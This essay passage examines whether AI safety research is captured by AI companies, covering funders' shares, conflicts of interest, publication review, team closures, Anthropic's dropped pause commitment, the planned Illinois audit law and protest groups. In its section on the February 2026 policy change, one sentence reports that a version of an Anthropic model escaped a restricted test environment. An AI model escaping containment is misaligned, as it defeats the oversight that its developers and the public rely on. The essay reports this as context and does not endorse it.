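Much AI safety research still appears outside ordinary scientific channels. The AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in machine-learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in this field. But university researchers who study language models complain that newcomers keep rediscovering existing methods, a problem outside reviewers might have pointed out.

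### Who pays

An informal digest of AI safety funders, compiled in mid-2026, gives rough figures for the largest donors, in millions of dollars:

| | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient Giving** | 400 | 1,000 |
| **Longview Philanthropy** | 60 | 350 |
| **Survival and Flourishing Fund** | 35 | 30 |
| **Macroscopic Ventures** | 30 | 100 |
| **OpenAI Foundation** | 0 | 250 |

Coefficient gave nearly three quarters of the 2025 total from all the funders in the digest. If the forecasts are right, its share will fall to a little over half in 2026. Its chief executive warned in a letter that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. If it did not rise at all, Coefficient's share would be about a third. These figures exclude government and company spending and count some money twice.

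A single donor with so much of the money can influence a field without meaning to, as happened with the civil rights and environmental grants. Coefficient has acknowledged its "blind spots" and asked for more funders. The letter also discloses that the chief executive's wife works at MATS, which shows how close the relationships are.

More donors will not necessarily make the field more independent of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. When Anthropic announced its first big funding round in 2021, it named as investors Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both men supported AI safety before Anthropic existed, so their investments do not explain why they support it, but they have had a financial stake in a company that some of their grantees judge.

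Donations resulting from Anthropic's public offering could far exceed all of this funding. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the November sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cited an estimate that each of the seven co-founders owned about 1.8 percent. If they still did, their pledges to give away 80 percent of their wealth would be worth about $150 billion, more than 250 times what the digest's funders gave in 2025. Newly issued shares will have reduced their stakes, and much of the money may go to other causes, such as malaria nets. Nobody can yet test the prediction that the money will capture the groups that receive it.

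Some groups have prepared for the conflict of interest. METR, which tests AI models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. This is stricter than the 2002 guidelines for company bioethicists, which allowed them to be paid and relied on managing the risks. In March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from employees of leading AI companies. Under Anthropic's safety policy, outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has pointed out that the company's employees could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviewing.

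Salaries may matter more than grants. Coefficient says in its letter that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions a year doing safety work at large AI companies, and that it will not match this. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic now asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Asking this shows that the company takes the problem seriously, but candidates can easily guess the answer that will help them get the job. Bioethicists who held stock in the companies they advised had the same conflict on a much smaller scale.

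### Who can object

Companies can limit dissent by deciding what their researchers may publish. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers and blog posts and commented mostly on how the work would look. According to the employee, researchers avoided projects they expected to have trouble publishing. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt fairly free of commercial pressure but suspected that avoiding it had become harder. Companies can have good reasons to review publications, since some safety research reveals trade secrets or describes how to misuse a model.

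OpenAI has also closed several safety teams. In May 2024 it disbanded its "superalignment" team, created less than a year earlier to study how to control AI systems smarter than people. Both its leaders had just resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI said it was integrating the work into its other research. That October it closed a team that advised on its readiness for very capable AI, and the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left partly to publish more freely. Spreading safety work across a company can be sensible, but it can also leave nobody with the authority to object. The number of people doing safety work before and after the closures would help show which happened, but OpenAI has not published it.

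Until 2024 OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists revealed this, the company apologized and released former employees from the promise. Dan Geer's dismissal from @stake showed that people could lose their jobs for speaking out. OpenAI's agreements could have made criticism expensive even for people who had already left.

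Employees at Anthropic have been surprisingly outspoken. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September 2026. He was concerned that Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with part of what Coxon had said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also wrote in partial support of Coxon.

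Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Hubinger's statement is weaker evidence against the capture view than it first appears, because Anthropic already tells the public that AI is dangerous. A senior employee publicly asking Anthropic to stop building larger models, and keeping the job, would be better evidence.

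Not every departure is a protest against an employer. In February, a safety researcher who had left Anthropic wrote that "the world is in peril", but ArcaMax quotes him as adding that the danger came from several connected crises, not only from AI. A July 2026 statement called *Pacing the Frontier* is also ambiguous. A copy of its signatures (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, but 267 of the 1,134 signed anonymously. Those who gave their names include OpenAI's chief scientist, and employees take less of a risk when their own leaders sign first.

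The sharpest criticism of Anthropic has come from outside the company. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, and says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Bill McKibben, a founder of the climate group 350.org.

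The field would hardly have produced this statement if Anthropic had thoroughly captured it. But the signers at the top of the list all work elsewhere, many as professors, and a few have run competing AI companies or campaigned for faster development. As in computer security, critics can speak freely when they do not need the company's business, although people who disliked these companies may also have chosen not to work for them.

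### The February 2026 policy change

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a safety policy that dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. According to City AM, the policy still sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down.

This can be read as mission drift. The commitment became harder to keep once Anthropic had powerful competitors and investors, and the company gained by dropping it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* places the change in a sequence of events that year. A version of one of the company's models escaped from a restricted test environment in April, and in June the White House used national security powers to force two Anthropic models offline worldwide.

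On the other reading, Anthropic learned that pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead, as it now argues. Someone with no Anthropic shares could accept this argument, but would also expect the company to work hard for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safety regulation. The November statement calls the regulation Anthropic lobbies for "self-serving". One way to check would be to see whether Anthropic supports rules that would burden it more than its rivals.

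The arms controllers of the 1960s also gave up a demand they thought unrealistic, but they replaced it with a series of agreements that limited both superpowers and that each could check. Anthropic dropped a promise that limited only itself, and no binding agreement among AI companies has replaced it. Thomas Schelling was still defending his position in his late eighties, when he had nothing to gain from it. Few of the people who defend Anthropic's change have left the company, so similar evidence of disinterested support does not yet exist.

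Other parts of the field, such as MIRI and PauseAI, have kept the larger aim and still want governments to halt the development of more powerful systems. The branch that depends on selling AI has moved furthest from a pause, as the conditional view predicts. Selection could also explain this pattern, because people who wanted a halt were never likely to join an AI company.

### Who would certify the auditors

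No law has yet required anyone to hire an AI safety specialist, but an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will come close by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

Mandatory annual audits could do for AI safety what federal research rules did for bioethics. Once companies have to pay for an audit every year, people can make a career of auditing them, training programs can prepare students for the work, and auditors can claim that only they are qualified to do it. Andrew Abbott called this kind of claim jurisdiction, and someone will have to decide who may make it.

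If companies can choose their auditors, they can pick ones who already think their systems are safe, as drug companies could pick agreeable ethicists. If the existing testing groups certify one another, they may repeat the history of the training analysts. The testing groups know the most about the work, but many of their staff share friends, funders and former employers with people at the companies they would audit. A state board would be more independent, though it would probably have to hire examiners from the same small pool of people.

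Accounting offers a partial model for AI safety. American states license accountants, and after Enron collapsed, Congress created a separate board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. But accountants had agreed on many of their standards long before then, and thousands of companies needed audits. There are only a few leading AI developers, so an auditor with three of them as clients would lose a third of its business by offending one.

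The content of an exam would matter as much as who set it. Nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model is safe, so an exam written in 2027 might mainly test whether candidates can follow the procedures companies already use. The certificate for hospital ethics consultants has the same weakness, but their field at least changes slowly.

### Protesters and policy experts

Most AI safety advocates have tried to influence governments and companies from inside. According to Transformer, their results include Britain's AI Security Institute, testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act, and a 2023 executive order by President Biden. But President Trump canceled the order, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

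Working inside has also affected what some experts say in public. In 2026, one AI policy writer apologized for discussing the most serious risks candidly in private chats but in tamer language in public. The writer had wanted to avoid abuse and feared losing influence. Richard Garwin's colleagues gave much the same reason for keeping quiet about the supersonic transport, although no secrecy rule prevented the AI policy writer from speaking.

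The protest groups are small. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said people who really understand the issue tend to dislike protesting. In 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, partly because a brief earlier protest had seemed too easy to ignore. That November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

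The split in ACT UP is a poor match for AI safety, because ACT UP's negotiators and protesters had belonged to the same organization. In AI safety the two groups have mostly been separate from the start, so they have less of a relationship to lose. They also have less chance to coordinate, and many AI policy experts would rather not be associated with protests.

AI protesters also lack the bargaining power that people with AIDS had as trial volunteers. The hundreds of employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would have much more if they ever refused to work on a model.

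### How well each case matches

| Earlier case | What AI safety has in common with it | Strength of the match | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bioethics: founding questions** | Employers want help with immediate problems | Partial, because work on current models may also answer the founders' questions | What the same researchers worked on before and after joining a company |
| **Psychoanalysis: credentials** | Insiders choose and recommend newcomers | Partial, because MATS has many mentors and studies its own selection | How applicants who openly disagree with the field fare |
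| **Atomic scientists: advisers' dissent** | Insiders fear that speaking out will cost them influence | Partial, because companies, not governments, employ many of the insiders | What safety staff tell their managers in private |
| **Arms control: smaller aims** | A demand to stop gave way to managing the risk | Weak for Anthropic's policy, because no mutual agreement replaced the promise | Whether Anthropic would ever have paused |
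| **Environmentalism: donors** | A few large donors supply most of the philanthropic money | Strong for concentration, unknown for its effects | Which applicants donors rejected, and what those groups did next |
| **Paid bioethicists** | Reviewers may depend on the companies they judge | Strong | Who will pay the auditors, and whether critical ones keep their clients |
| **Hackers: hiring the critics** | Companies employ people who warn about their products | Strong for hiring, weaker for results, because a software flaw is easier to demonstrate than a future catastrophe | How many proposals from safety staff companies reject |
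| **AIDS activism: inside and outside** | Policy experts and protesters want some of the same things | Weak, because they were never one organization and protesters have little bargaining power | Whether AI protests help or harm the policy experts |
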